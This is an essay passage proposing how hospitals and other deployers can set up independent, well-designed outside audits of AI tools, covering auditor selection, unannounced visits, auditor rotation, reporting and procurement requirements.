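A deployer can arrange an outside audit on good terms before any law requires one. The suggestions below are inferences from shipping, New York and the developers' agreements, and no study has tested them together.

The people being audited should not choose their auditor. In the hospital group with four emergency departments, the accountable executive who bought the triage tool should have no say in the choice. The board could choose the auditor and pay the fee from its own budget. Better still, a regional health authority or an insurer could assign one from an approved list, so that the group couldn't shop around.

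The fee should be the same whatever the auditor finds, and managers shouldn't be able to end the contract because of a bad report. The auditor also shouldn't sell the group any other services, and especially shouldn't help write the procedures it will later examine.

Several hospitals that use the same tool could share the cost of auditing its provider, much as oil companies share inspection reports. If 20 hospitals each paid €5,000, they would have €100,000, enough for a much more thorough audit than any could buy alone. Each hospital would still need to check its own departments, because a sound tool can fail in a badly staffed department.

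The auditor should settle the scope of the audit after talking to staff, and be free to widen it. The scope should include the people who can stop the tool, the contract with the provider and any AI system missing from the official list. If the hospital refuses access to something, the auditor should say so in the audit report.

Some visits should be unannounced. Suppose a department is short of nurses on a quarter of its nights, and staff then skip checks. With three weeks' notice, managers could fill every gap before the auditor arrived. An auditor who visited on four random nights would have a 68 per cent chance of seeing at least one short-staffed shift, or 90 per cent over eight nights. The hospital can arrange identity passes and confidentiality agreements at the start of the year, so that the auditor needs nobody's permission on the night.

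Changing auditors every few years makes them less likely to grow too friendly with managers or too used to the same faults. New auditors cost more at first because they have to learn how the department works. The group might change firms every three or four years and have the old and new auditors overlap for one audit.

That overlap also lets the hospital test the auditors. Suppose the outgoing auditor checks 100 random cases and reports two breaches of procedure. The new auditor checks the same 100 without seeing that report and finds eight, including the original two. The outgoing auditor therefore caught no more than a quarter of the breaches. Because both checked the same cases, a difference in samples can't explain the gap.

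The board should receive the full report. The public version can leave out patients' details and security weaknesses, but the auditor should write it and be free to say whether the cuts were fair. It should state the model version, the number of cases checked, what the auditor could not see, and which findings remain open. When the provider replaces the model, the hospital should add a note listing the findings that no longer apply.

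Large customers can insist on much of this when they buy. A national health service or a big insurer could refuse any AI tool whose provider won't accept unannounced audits, just as an oil company can refuse a tanker. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with stricter ones for health care and defence. But buyers should agree on one set of requirements. If 30 hospitals each send a small provider a different questionnaire, its engineers will spend their time filling in forms, as ships' officers already do.
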